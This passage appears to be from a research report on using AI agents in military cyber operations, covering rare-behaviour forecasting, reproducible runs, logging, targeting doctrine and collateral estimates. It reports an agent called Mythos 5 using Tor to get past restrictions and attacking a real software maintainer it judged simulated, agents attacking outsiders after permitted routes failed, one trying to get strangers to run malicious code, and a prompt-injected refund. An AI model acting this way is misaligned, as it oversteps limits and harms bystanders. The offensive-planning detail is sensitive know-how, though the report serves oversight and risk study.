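Direct counting needs so many runs that researchers have looked for ways to forecast rare behaviour from small tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) take a few hundred or a thousand requests and measure the chance that each one produces a given behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A request that has never produced the behaviour may still have a probability of one in 10,000. They then study how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

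Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. In extreme value theory, the top end of such a distribution can take three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel. On that assumption, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose testers find that one request in 100 has a probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln Q falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Another fall of a quarter gives 5.18, so the riskiest of 10,000 requests should have a probability of about 0.56%. For 100,000 requests, the forecast is about 2.1%.

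Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used up to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among as many as 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that assumed a bell curve was too low 72% of the time.

A tenfold error in the forecast matters a great deal to a planner. If the forecast rate of harmful actions is 0.1% per operation and the true rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, the chance of at least one harmful action over 200 operations is between 2% and 87%. That precision may still be enough for a developer deciding which weaknesses to fix first.

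These tests used single requests, each with one answer, and the method would be much harder to apply to an agent. In most of the tests, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities, without generating thousands of answers. This isn't possible for an agent, because it can reach the same harm by countless paths that depend on what its tools return. Measuring a probability of 0.01% for one tasking by repetition would take tens of thousands of runs, which the method was supposed to avoid.

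The method also assumes that test requests and real ones come from the same distribution, so it is unreliable when the test range differs from the real target. It forecasts the worst case among many different requests, which could help a command that plans hundreds of operations find the taskings most likely to go wrong, but is less useful for deciding on a single operation.

OpenAI's September 2026 addendum on GPT-6.1 Sol, which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating the internal traffic of the company's coding agent. It reports that the rate of reasoning about being in a simulation was 0.76% in that traffic. Most of a coding agent's work is ordinary software development, however, so such a forecast would reveal little about an agent inside an opponent's network.

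A technique called splitting, which engineers use to estimate the chance of rare accidents, suits agents better. It divides the harmful event into stages and measures each separately. Suppose 4% of runs reach a dead end, and 5% of agents at a dead end attack an outsider, so the overall rate is 0.2%. A team could do 250 full runs, of which about 10 would reach a dead end. It could save the state of the range and the agent's text at those points, then restart from them 200 times in total, which would produce about 10 attacks. Direct counting would need about 2,600 full runs for an equally precise estimate.

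AISI's replay of the July incident from a saved point was a partial version of this, since it measured what Mythos 5 did next but not how often a run would reach that point. Splitting also has limits, because restarts from the same few saved points are not fully independent and the team has to know in advance which situations are dangerous. Before July, few testers would have thought to save a run at the point when an agent began searching the internet for the names in its exercise.

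Limits in the harness are another way to reduce the number of rehearsals needed. If an agent attempts a forbidden action in 20% of runs, and a block on outside traffic fails to stop one attempt in 1,000, the harmful action gets through in 0.02% of runs. The block is ordinary software, so testers can try it thousands of times in an afternoon without running an agent. This estimate assumes that the agent's attempts resemble the testers', but an agent with hours to work may look for a way around the block. In the July incident, Mythos 5 used Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, to get past some of the restrictions on the code-sharing site.

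## Can an agent's run be reproduced?

When an agent does something harmful in a rehearsal, the team will want to run it again and watch more closely. This usually works for conventional software, because the same program with the same input tends to fail in the same way. An agent may behave perfectly the second time, leaving the team with a bad run it can't explain. How well the team can reproduce the run depends on what it wants to reproduce.

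### Three kinds of reproducibility

A run is reproducible bit for bit if the same input always gives the same output, down to the last token. Engineers need this to find faults, because they can then change one part of the system at a time and know that any difference in the output comes from that change.

A result is statistically reproducible if a new batch of runs gives the same rates within a stated margin, even though individual runs differ. If an agent takes down the practice server in 70 of 100 runs one month and 66 of 100 the next, its success rate has been reproduced to within four percentage points. Planners need this kind of reproducibility because they work with probabilities.

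Investigators need to reconstruct one particular run, which means establishing from its records what the agent did, in what order, and what it got back each time. They don't need to run the agent again.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a similar division and argues that a claim of reproducibility is incomplete unless it specifies a level and a test. It lists forensic audits as one use of bit-for-bit repetition, but an investigator who already has the complete text of a run gains little from having the model generate it again.

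Whether an agent's runs look consistent or erratic depends on what people compare and how many attempts they make. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 runs on invented financial cases. On one set of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three attempts 84% of the time, but used the same tools in the same order only 26% of the time. A system that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time will usually give the same answer across three attempts, but will do so across eight attempts only 43% of the time.

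### The same output every time

Repeating a run bit for bit first requires control of the model. Providers change the models they host, so *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats re-running a prompt a month later as a new experiment. A team that holds a model's weights, the numbers set in training, can freeze them together with the software and the type of GPU, but this limits which models it can use. Happe and colleagues note that until recently autonomous attack agents needed models that companies offered only through an API, although newer research suggests that small local models can compete.

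If the scores are identical, a fixed seed makes the random draws repeat, so the model produces the same tokens even at a temperature above 0. On a shared server, each request needs its own seed, because otherwise other users' requests can affect which random number each token gets. Several serving programs now offer per-request seeds.

An agent that carries its own model and sends one request at a time avoids the effect of batch size. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, observed that a local model run this way with a fixed seed replayed exactly. However, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, got two or three different outputs when they repeated one prompt on a high-end GPU at a batch size of one, always taking the top-scoring token. At the 280th token, one score had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of two candidates. The variation disappeared when they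 switched off one of the GPU's software libraries. A team therefore has to test its own set-up even when nothing else is using the machine.

Agents that share a server need another remedy, called batch-invariant computation. Ordinary server software divides up its sums according to the size of the batch, which affects the rounding. Batch-invariant software always divides a sum in the same way, so the result does not depend on how busy the server is. It can be slower, because it can no longer pick the fastest way to divide each sum.

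The slowdown from making inference deterministic varies a lot. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% on an eight-billion-parameter model, compared with 61.5% for the first version from Thinking Machines Lab. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that batch-invariant computation cut a server's output by up to 74% with much larger models. In that worst case, a team would need almost four times as many machines to do the same work.

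Newer methods fix the shape of the batch instead, so the ordinary, faster software splits the sums the same way each time. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt alone, then fill every later batch up to 256 places with blanks. This gave 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant computation, but it wastes computation when only a few requests are active. Qi and colleagues put prompts in rows of a fixed width and measured a slowdown of under 1% on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Neither method guarantees identical results if the team changes the hardware or the software version.

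Removing the effect of other requests in a batch could make an agent's runs much easier to reproduce. Qi and colleagues gave a model 188 requests that called for a tool and changed only the other requests in the batch. In two cases, the model asked for a different tool action. If every step of a 50-step run carried that 1.1% risk independently, about 41% of runs would include at least one changed action. Because this estimate rests on only two cases, the true share of runs could be anywhere from 14% to 86%.

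Even so, the method is not yet standard. vLLM, a widely used serving program, still labels the feature as beta on its documentation page, *Batch Invariance*, and operators have to switch it on themselves. LMSYS recommends its own version mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Some of the demand comes from companies that train models, because small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that learns from them can destabilise training. Jiang (2026) removed nearly all of that mismatch in *IsoExec*, but each training step took 25% longer.

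### Lowering the temperature

Lowering the temperature, which many operators would try first, is a poor substitute for fixing the seed. In a study of software repair, Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores varied between repeated batches at least as much at temperature 0 as at the developers' recommended settings.

Lowering the temperature to 0 also reduced one model's success rate. DeepSWE, a model trained for programming, solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and only 20.4% at 0. With a different harness, its rate fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the higher rates at 1.0 to the exploration that random choices allow. Devstral 2, a stronger model, solved about 64% of the tasks both at its recommended temperature of 0.2 and at 0, but this was a much smaller change in temperature.

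Studies disagree on how much temperature affects attacking agents. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) found that temperatures near 1.0 raised success rates on hacking exercises, particularly for strong models, though lower settings were a reasonable compromise where precision mattered. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports a joint exercise by government AI institutes, found that one model did best on cyber tasks between 0.85 and 1.0, and another at 0.55. By contrast, *PentestEval* (2025) scored the separate stages of a test attack at 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, and no stage's score changed by more than 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. Those scores are averages across models, so gains for one model could have cancelled losses for another. Scoring each stage separately also keeps differences at one stage from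 compounding in later ones, as they do in a whole run.

A team therefore has to measure the effect on its own agent and then rehearse at the temperature it will use in the operation. If it rehearses at 0 and operates at 1.0, it will have seen only the model's most likely choices. *Stochastic CHAOS* warns that a system can look very safe in deterministic tests and still produce harmful outputs when sampled.

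### From the laboratory to the field

If a team runs its agent on its own hardware with frozen weights and a fixed seed, and resets its cyber range completely before each run, the agent does exactly the same thing every time. The team then learns nothing new by repeating the rehearsal. Showing that harmful actions occur in fewer than 1% of operations takes 299 clean runs, but these identical runs would count as one observation. The agent will either do harm on a given network or not, so the uncertainty is about what share of networks would trigger the harm. To estimate that share, the team would have to rehearse on many different ranges.

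A deterministic agent repeats itself only while its input stays the same, so its behaviour on the range will not necessarily carry over to the target. The team also cannot choose a seed that worked well on the range and trust it elsewhere. The agent described earlier lists the machines on a network with a probability of 0.67 and otherwise reads the public pages or asks a question. With a seed that produces a draw of 0.60, it lists the machines. On the real network, the agent might have read slightly different text that lowers that probability to 0.55, and the same seed and draw would then make it read the public pages.

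Even identical actions can have different results. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran the fixed code from 71 failed agent runs in a simulated set of everyday apps. With the original settings restored, 42 runs matched on printed output, changes to the database and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. In most of the 26 additional cases, only the printed output had differed. That is harmless for a fixed program, but a live agent would have read the different output and might have acted differently.

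They also found four cases in which the outputs and test results matched but the stored data did not. In one, the same request got the same response but changed the database differently. An operator who compared only what the agent saw would have missed this. An operator would have to expect more such differences on an opponent's network, where nobody can reset the random numbers or inspect the database.

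### Freezing the plan

Another way to make a run predictable again is to take the model out of the operation itself. The agent explores a cyber range and proposes a sequence of actions. People review the proposal, remove what they don't want, and turn the rest into a fixed script that runs without a model.

*Good to Go* (2026) describes a system that does something similar for recurring routine tasks, but without the human review. It records the agent's tool calls during a first run, checks that the conditions the task depends on hold, and turns the record into a template. It then replays the template without calling the model, filling in current values for details such as dates. The 99% success rate in the paper's title is for routine tasks that no one is trying to stop.

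A frozen script restores much of what planners lose when they use an agent. Reviewers can list all of its actions and branches, and a single rehearsal on an accurate copy of the target shows what it will do there. A script can still behave in ways its author did not expect on a real network, as the Morris worm did, but it will not generate new actions that nobody reviewed.

The script also cannot adapt. Suppose the team freezes the script for taking down the web server on Monday and runs it on Friday. If an administrator has installed an update in the meantime, the weakness may be gone, and the script will fail at that step. If it stops halfway, it may leave the server damaged but running and alert the defenders. Access tokens recorded on Monday may also have expired, and Wang and colleagues note that some systems refuse a change based on an outdated copy of a file. The most serious risk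 is that the server's old address may now belong to another machine, which the script would then attack.

A script can go out of date quickly even if each fact it relies on rarely changes. Suppose it relies on 20 facts about the network, and each has a 0.5% chance of changing on any day. The probability that all 20 still hold after four days is 0.995⁸⁰, or about 67%. After 30 days, it is about 5%. These rates are invented, but the example shows why a frozen plan should be valid for only a short time.

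Checks can prevent some of the harm. Before each step, the script can confirm the target's name, software version and role, and stop if anything has changed. Stricter checks reduce the risk of hitting the wrong machine but make the script stop more often. The team also has to decide what happens when the script stops. If the agent takes over, it acts unrehearsed just when the permitted route has closed. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders most often in that situation.

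A compromise is to fix only the final stage in advance. The agent finds its own way through the network, and a reviewed script carries out the effect once the agent has identified the target. The harness can enforce this division by giving the agent no other means of shutting anything down. This makes the intended effect predictable, but the agent could still cause collateral effects while moving through the network, for example by locking accounts or overloading a fragile machine.

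### What the records show

After an incident, investigators depend on what the harness saved. *Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between recording that an action happened and recording enough to reconstruct it. A log may show that an agent queried a database but omit the query and the data returned. If an attacking agent's log entry reads only "ran a command on a remote machine", investigators cannot tell from it which machine it was or what the command did.

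Khatchadourian recommends saving each tool's name, inputs, results and errors, and keeping retries separate from the attempts they follow. But the study's own test software rewrote the logs whenever an agent's decision had changed between attempts, and left the tool results blank. The results were therefore missing from the cases most worth investigating.

Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes a ledger in which each entry includes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. The ledger stores only fingerprints of the agent's inputs and outputs, which protects secrets, but investigators can't work out what the agent did from the fingerprints alone if no one keeps the originals.

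Full logging also has drawbacks. According to Huo and colleagues, a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure. *Chronicle* (2026), which describes a tool for testing agents with recorded runs, warns that a recording may contain secrets or personal data. In a military operation, a log left on the target would show the opponent how the attack worked, and sending it out could reveal the agent. An agent inside an air-gapped system may be unable to send its log.

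A run can be replayed exactly from a complete log, even if the model is not deterministic. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each response from the model and the tools, and returns it when the same request comes up again. Since the replay never calls the model, it gives the same result every time. Investigators can use it to step through the run, but it cannot show what else the agent might have done.

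*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests replaying recorded tool results to a live model to compare a new version of the model with the old one on past cases, without touching any live system. But Khatchadourian points out that recorded results are not enough if the agent asks for something new. If an attacking agent chooses a different machine at step five, there will be no recorded results for that machine, and only a working copy of the network could supply them.

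An investigator can answer some questions from the log without running the model. *Faramesh* (2026) proposes recording enough about each authorisation decision that an investigator can re-evaluate it later. The harness's rules are ordinary software, so the same request should always get the same decision. Re-evaluation can show whether the harness should have blocked an action, but not why the agent requested it.

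### Why the agent did it

An earlier step in an agent's run often makes the damaging one likely. Shah gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message containing hidden instructions, decides to pay a refund it shouldn't, and then pays it. The decisive step is the decision, and the payment follows from it. Language models are poor at finding the decisive step by reading logs, with a best accuracy of about 14% on a benchmark Shah cites.

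Shah's alternative is to return to a step, let the model choose again and continue the run from there, repeating this many times. Suppose a 30-step run ended with an attack on an outsider. If 20% of the runs restarted at step 10 end the same way, but nearly all of those restarted at step 11 do, the choice at step 10 committed the agent to the attack. This method requires the original model, a full record of the text it had read, and an environment the team can reset. Shah used simulated tools and left out real ones with lasting effects. A military team could use the method on a range, but could only approximate it for an operation on an opponent's network. Hydari and Iqbal say that fixed seeds can help to replay or approximate a bad run if the team logged the context, tool results and settings.

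Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, but it may not give investigators a full explanation of the action. The reasoning can influence the action, because it becomes part of the text from which the model chooses its next step, though the model generates it in the same way as any other text and may leave out a factor that led to the choice. Some companies also show their customers only a summary of the reasoning.

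Mythos 5 justified its attack in the July incident by concluding that the maintainer was simulated. In AISI's replays, it kept attacking even after researchers had filled the summary of its earlier work with evidence that the maintainer was real. The attack therefore probably did not depend on its stated conclusion.

Investigators can test an agent's stated reason for an action in the same way, by editing the reason or the evidence behind it and rerunning the model from that point. If the action rarely changes, it did not depend on that reason. A team that rents its model has to run these tests before the provider retires the model.

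## How can planners forecast effects when the agent's path varies?

Military planners have to forecast an operation's effects before launch because other units time their actions around it. The method in US doctrine for forecasting the effects of cyber operations works best when a tool's developer can describe in advance how the tool behaves. An agent that chooses its own route makes each part of the forecast harder.

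Suppose a commander wants to delay an opponent's fuel deliveries at the start of a ground attack, and the staff propose using an agent to disable the server that schedules the tankers. The operation and its numbers are fictional.

### What planners have to forecast

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US publication on targeting, covers how staffs choose and rank targets and match a response to each. Analysts have to explain how acting on a target would produce the desired effect. Here the desired effect is that dispatchers can't use the server for six hours from 02:00, and the analysts argue that tankers without schedules will leave late.

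The staff then have to match a tool to the target. The 2018 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-12*, the latest public edition, requires cyber tools to "reliably create the intended effects". Developers build each tool on assumptions about the target, which may be as simple as its operating system or as specific as a hardware serial number. They should document these assumptions, and any that intelligence can't confirm add to the risk. Other things being equal, the Joint Chiefs prefer tools that depend on few assumptions or that an operator can reconfigure.

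An agent can adapt to an operating system nobody expected, but its developer can't document its behaviour as fully as that of a fixed tool. The staff therefore have less information for judging whether it will reliably create the intended effect.

Timing is even harder to forecast, because successful runs can differ in length by many hours, as GPT-6.2 Astra's did on AISI's Zero Energy range. If the staff launched the agent early enough for a slow run to finish by 02:00, a fast run might take the tanker server down well before then.

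The staff can reduce this problem by separating access from effect. The agent could get in days earlier and wait, and a script that people have reviewed could shut the server down at 02:00. The Joint Chiefs already treat access as a separate task that can take a long time. Waiting gives defenders more time to find the agent, though. If they have a 3% chance of finding it each day, it has a 74% chance of still being there after ten days (0.97¹⁰).

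Planners also estimate what else the operation will affect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish cascading effects, which travel from the target to connected systems, from compounding effects, which arise when several effects interact. Collateral effects are effects on civilians and their property. An order can restrict a force to operations likely to have little or no collateral effect. The estimate informs the commander about risk and is separate from the legal test of proportionality.

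Planners also have to consider whether friendly forces can end the effect when they choose. They could restart a server that a tool has switched off, but not restore one that it has wiped. The staff can write instructions for reversing a fixed tool's changes beforehand, but an agent's changes depend on the route it takes, so they need the log from that run to know what to reverse.

Finally, the staff have to check that the operation won't disrupt anyone else's. Intelligence agencies may be collecting information on the same network, and an attack could expose them. The Joint Chiefs therefore require, as far as practicable, an "intelligence gain/loss" assessment, which weighs the value of the operation against the intelligence sources it might lose. Checking for these conflicts is difficult even with a conventional tool because so many agencies and allies are involved.

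For an agent, the assessment has to cover every machine it might touch. Suppose an ally is quietly reading messages on a mail server in the same network. The agent searches that server in a quarter of its runs, and defenders notice one in five of those searches. The operation has a 5% chance of ending the ally's access to its source, even if the tanker server goes down on time. The staff could block the mail server in the harness, but if the agent carries its harness onto the target network and defenders capture it, they would see from the block list which machine matters.

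### What is not public

C4ISRNET's *DoD makes significant updates to cyber operations doctrine* (2018) reported that JP 3-12, previously classified, had become unclassified that year, with a classified appendix. The appendix covers planning, especially for missions outside US networks, so it may answer some of these questions.

The public rules on collateral damage are also out of date. The Pentagon released the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) under freedom of information law, but that is edition B, and the instruction had reached edition E by 2025. In 2015 there was no joint method for estimating the collateral effects of cyber operations. The instruction required commands to develop a repeatable one with Cyber Command, and later editions may contain it.

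Planners use a tool called Cyber Operations Lethality and Effectiveness (COLE) to model a network and predict the effects of an operation on it, according to *Joint Technical Coordinating Group for Munitions Effectiveness (JTCG/ME) Program*, a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. Version 4.1, which the Pentagon deployed in the 2025 financial year, includes an optimiser that generates possible attack paths.

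ARA's *COLE* software calculates the probability that a sequence of attacks will produce an effect, according to its developer's page. The calculation requires the characteristics of the weapons and the weaknesses of the target. An agent does not provide this information in advance, because during the run it may find a weakness that was not in the model or build a tool to exploit it. No public document explains whether COLE can represent an attacker that chooses its own sequence.

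### Three routes to one server

Planners could still use the method by treating the agent's route as another uncertain quantity. Suppose the staff have rehearsed enough to know the agent's behaviour exactly, and its runs fall into three groups.

On route A, the agent goes directly to the tanker server. On route B, it passes through a file server that other departments use. On route C, it takes over the hosting platform that runs the tanker server and shuts the whole platform down, along with systems belonging to a civilian freight company. Route C resembles an approach that human planners choose deliberately, but here the agent chooses it. The Joint Chiefs note that when direct access is unavailable, an attack on a related system can sometimes produce a similar effect.

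The table shows what would happen in 2,000 runs. Spill-over means harm to any system other than the target.

| Route | Runs | Successes | Runs with spill-over | Share of all runs with spill-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 (70%) | 1,260 (90%) | 14 (1%) | 14% |
| B | 500 (25%) | 400 (80%) | 25 (5%) | 25% |
| C | 100 (5%) | 60 (60%) | 60 (60%) | 61% |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,720 (86%) | 99 (5%) | 100% |

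A planner who based the forecast on the typical run, route A, would predict a 90% chance of success and a 1% chance of spill-over. The true chance of success is slightly lower, but the true chance of spill-over is 5%, five times the forecast. Most of the harm comes from the route the agent takes least often, in 5% of runs, and a team that rehearsed ten times would have about a 60% chance of never seeing it (0.95¹⁰).

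Even the 5% figure leaves out how severe the spill-over would be. Suppose that spill-over on routes A and B affects one extra server, while spill-over on route C affects 40. The average is then about 1.2 extra servers per run, but about 95% of runs would affect none, 2% would affect one, and 3% would affect 40. A commander might accept a small chance of disrupting one server but refuse a 3% chance of shutting down a freight company. To make that choice, the commander needs to know how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be.

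The staff could also use the table to change the operation. If a harness rule blocks access to the hosting platform, and the runs that would have taken route C split between A and B in the usual proportions, the chance of spill-over falls to about 2%. The chance of success rises slightly, to 87%, because route C was also the least reliable.

That result depends on what the agent does when route C is blocked. If it tries C only after the other two routes have failed, blocking C will turn those runs into failures, and the success rate will fall to 83%. The agent might also find a fourth route that nobody has seen, with its own risk. In AISI's simulations, models attacked outsiders most readily after their permitted routes had failed. The staff would therefore have to rehearse again with the block in place before relying on the 2% figure.

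Planners can estimate the chance that the agent's next run will take a route not seen in rehearsal. A standard statistical method, the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of routes that appeared exactly once by the number of runs. If 40 rehearsals produce 26 runs on route A, 11 on B, 2 on C and 1 on D, the chance is about 1 in 40, or 2.5%. The method is unreliable for small samples. Ten rehearsals that split six to four between A and B would give an estimate of zero, even though the agent could still take route C.

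The estimate also depends on what counts as a route. In Erdem's tests, GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences of attack phases in 100 runs. At least 96 of those sequences appeared only once, so the next run would almost certainly follow a new one. But the tests used only one server, so all 100 runs followed the same route if a route is defined by the machines touched. For a collateral estimate, it makes sense to group runs by the machines and accounts they affect, since two runs that work through the same machines in a different order will usually put the same people at risk.

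Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, staffs normally give a building with several aimpoints the collateral rating of its worst aimpoint. The same rule would rate the agent's operation by route C, which has a 60% chance of spill-over. This would exaggerate the danger, because a bomber may hit every aimpoint but the agent will take only one route. The rule would still be safer than rating the operation by its most common route, and it is practical when staffs know that a dangerous route exists but have too few runs to estimate how often the agent takes it.

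### Are bombs any more predictable?

The strongest reason to think that agents need no special treatment is that conventional weapons are random too. Bombs miss, shells scatter and some warheads fail to explode, but commanders can still approve strikes because planners have measured this randomness and included it in their estimates.

The 2015 instruction shows how. CE90 is the radius of the circle around the aimpoint in which 90% of weapons are expected to land. Planners may also be wrong about where the target is, and a second radius, TLE90, measures that error. They combine the two as

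TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

If a bomb has a CE90 of 9 metres and the target's position is uncertain by 12 metres, the total error is 15 metres. Planners allow for the distance at which the warhead can cause harm, draw the resulting circle on a map, and look for civilian buildings inside it. For the first levels of analysis, they choose a distance at which a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound.

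Planners can use a distribution of harm for bombs without knowing where a particular bomb will land. If they had an equivalent for agents, randomness alone would be no reason to reject agents. An agent's distribution would have to be measured, stay the same long enough to be useful, and have some limit on the kinds of harm it includes.

Conventional weapons are far better measured than AI agents. Planners have data on how often each munition works, how accurately it lands and how vulnerable each type of target is. *JTCG/ME*, a report for the 2023 financial year by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, counted more than 90,000 strike products, which analysts use to study strikes and validate their software. By comparison, the best result on Zero Energy rests on 12 runs. Even for Cyber Command's existing joint warfighting architecture, DOT&E found too little data for a preliminary assessment of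 effectiveness.

This gap is the easiest to close, at least on a cyber range, because agent runs are inexpensive and testers can reset the range after each one, whereas they can't reset a building after bombing it.

However, the measurements would not stay valid for long, because many cyber tools depend on a particular flaw that the opponent can repair at any time. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon's weapon tester pushes for better assessments of offensive cyber tools* (2021) quotes a 2019 interview with General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command. He said that a JDAM, a common guided bomb, might be useful for five, ten or fifteen years, whereas "our capabilities rarely last six months, let alone six years".

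An agent might last longer than such a tool, since it can look for another flaw when the first one disappears. But the statistics on its behaviour would then be out of date, even though the agent still worked. In the example, if an opponent repaired the flaw that route A relies on, and A's runs divided between B and C in the usual ratio of five to one, the success rate would fall only from 86% to 77%, but the chance of spill-over would nearly triple, to 14%. A team that monitored only the success rate could miss most of the change.

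The model can change as well. Chauvin and colleagues found about 2.2 suspected changes a year per model at one hosting company. If changes occur at random at that rate, there is a 67% chance of at least one within six months. A force that holds the model's weights can prevent changes to the model, but not to the target. *Cyber C2* (Salmond, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), a study by Australian defence scientists, argues that cyberspace is unusually malleable, so small alterations can have dramatic consequences. A bomb's accuracy also varies with conditions, but the same physics applies on the test range and over the target.

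Bombs and agents differ most in the kinds of harm they can do. A bomb that misses still explodes within a certain distance of its path, and planners can check a map to see who lives there. For cyber operations, the 2015 instruction warns that physical distance may matter less than the number of network links to the next system, or how similar its code is. An agent can also cause a different type of harm from the effect its operators intended. In AISI's July tests on a simulated network, one agent tried to persuade strangers to run malicious code, and a forecast based on distance from that network would not have included them.

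The harness can provide part of the missing limit. If the agent can reach only 20 named machines, and its tools can only read files and stop one service, planners can list the possible harms within those limits, much as they list buildings inside a circle. The estimate is only as reliable as the harness's enforcement of those limits. It also leaves out cascading effects, such as a pharmacy that can't open because one of the 20 machines also handles its deliveries.

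Conventional estimates also leave out some risks, so the comparison is closer than it first appears. The 2015 method assumes that weapons work as designed, and it excludes secondary explosions, such as a fuel tank catching fire, because analysts can't predict them consistently. According to a footnote in the method, most collateral damage incidents come from people misidentifying the target, not from where the bomb landed.

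Planners can't safely copy these exclusions for agents. If the staff treated route C as a malfunction and left it out, they would discard 61% of the runs with spill-over and about 98% of the extra servers affected. Misidentification is also a different problem for agents, because people normally identify an air strike's target before anyone releases a weapon, while an agent may have to decide during the run whether a machine belongs to the opponent. Mythos 5 made this kind of error in July when it treated a real software maintainer as part of an exercise.

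Planners could therefore use an agent's risk estimate much as they use a bomb's if the agent has frozen weights, works on a tightly limited network and has completed thousands of recent rehearsals. No number of successes on a range would give them such an estimate for an agent that roams freely through an unmapped network.

### Does variation help or hinder the attacker?

Planners usually deal with an unreliable bomb by sending more than one. If each bomb has an 86% chance of destroying the target, two independent bombs have a 98% chance. Two independent agents with the same success rate would also have a 98% chance, but each would add a risk of spill-over. In the example, the chance of at least one spill-over would rise from 5% to nearly 10%. The agents could also interfere with each other, or one could alert the defenders to both.

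Sending the second agent only if the first fails would avoid some of that risk. If alerted defenders cut the second agent's chance of success to 40%, the overall chance is about 92%. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019) sets out the US doctrine for deciding whether to attack again. Staffs assess the damage to the target, the collateral damage and the weapon's performance, and may then recommend another attack.

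The staff also have to find out whether the first agent succeeded. JP 3-12 suggests looking outside the network where possible, for example by watching for dark streets after an attack on a power supply. For the tanker server, the staff could check whether the tankers leave late. That evidence would take hours to arrive, and the six-hour window might have closed by then.

Variation is an advantage when the attacker can retry without consequences. For example, two agents might attack copies of ten programs on the attacker's own computers. The first always breaks into the same six and fails on the other four. The second has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at any program. With one attempt per program, the first agent does better, breaking into six while the second averages five. After five attempts at each program, the first has still broken into six, while the second averages 9.7.

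Wei and colleagues observed a version of this trade-off when they trained a model further on its own successful attempts at hacking exercises. After ten passes through that material, the model did better on its first attempt at the exercises it had trained on, but its solutions became less varied and it did worse when allowed many attempts. They also found that giving an agent more steps in one run raised its success rate by diminishing amounts, partly because the agent often got stuck repeating the same command. In those cases, a fresh attempt that happens to start differently may help more than a longer one.

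This suggests that a developer has to decide how an agent will be used before making it more consistent. A criminal group scanning thousands of companies would want variety, since it needs to break into only some of them and may not care which. A commander who needs one server to stop at 02:00 would accept less variety for a better chance of success on the first attempt. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* calls inconsistency a critical shortcoming because active defences often prevent an attacker from repeating a stage. The paper's claim that agents could not yet sustain long attacks predates the Zero Energy results, but those runs faced no live defenders, so its point about repeating a stage still applies.

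Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies cyber conflict at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* (2026) that automation makes operations faster but not more effective, and may lower the odds of achieving a specific goal against a specific system. An agent might attack a supplier of the target by mistake, or invent a plausible version of the data it was meant to steal. Human supervision can prevent some of these errors, but it slows the operation. In Maschmeyer's view, attackers who gain speed, intensity or control tend to lose some of the other two.

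The main evidence is the intrusion at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents carried out 17,600 actions in four days, about one every 20 seconds. Maschmeyer attributes the quick detection to this volume of activity. But a noisy agent can still be predictable, like one that sets off alarms by scanning every machine on every run. As far as Maschmeyer's account shows, the agents also had no instruction to stay hidden, so the case provides little evidence of how they would behave if told to be stealthy.

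Maschmeyer's broader argument depends on AI being poor at creativity and deception. The evidence on creativity has weakened since two models found their own way through Zero Energy, a range with no planted route. Deception is harder to judge because the range had no human defenders. The argument therefore holds best for operations like the tanker example, where the attacker has one target, one chance and a fixed hour, and must avoid discovery beforehand. It is weaker for campaigns that succeed if any one of a thousand attempts gets through.

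If the staff have a good copy of the tanker network, they could run the agent on it several hundred times, see which routes it finds, and choose the one with the best balance between the chance of success and the risk of spill-over. They could then limit the agent to that route or turn the route into a script. In the example, route A alone has a 90% chance of success and a 1% chance of spill-over, which is better on both counts than letting the agent choose. This advantage lasts only while route A stays open on the real network.

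## What does the law require a commander to foresee?

The law of armed conflict judges an attack partly by the civilian harm its planners could expect, so lawyers can use a planner's forecast as evidence. Much of that law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts some of the same rules as binding and follows others as policy. An agent's variation from run to run matters legally both when a state acquires a weapon and when a commander decides to use it.

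The law does not require a commander to predict every step an agent takes. If ten runs take ten routes through machines that all belong to the opponent's army, the differences have little legal importance. They become important when some routes harm civilians.

### Reviewing a weapon that can change

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances, a process called a weapons review. The state conducts the review itself, and its conclusion does not bind other states.

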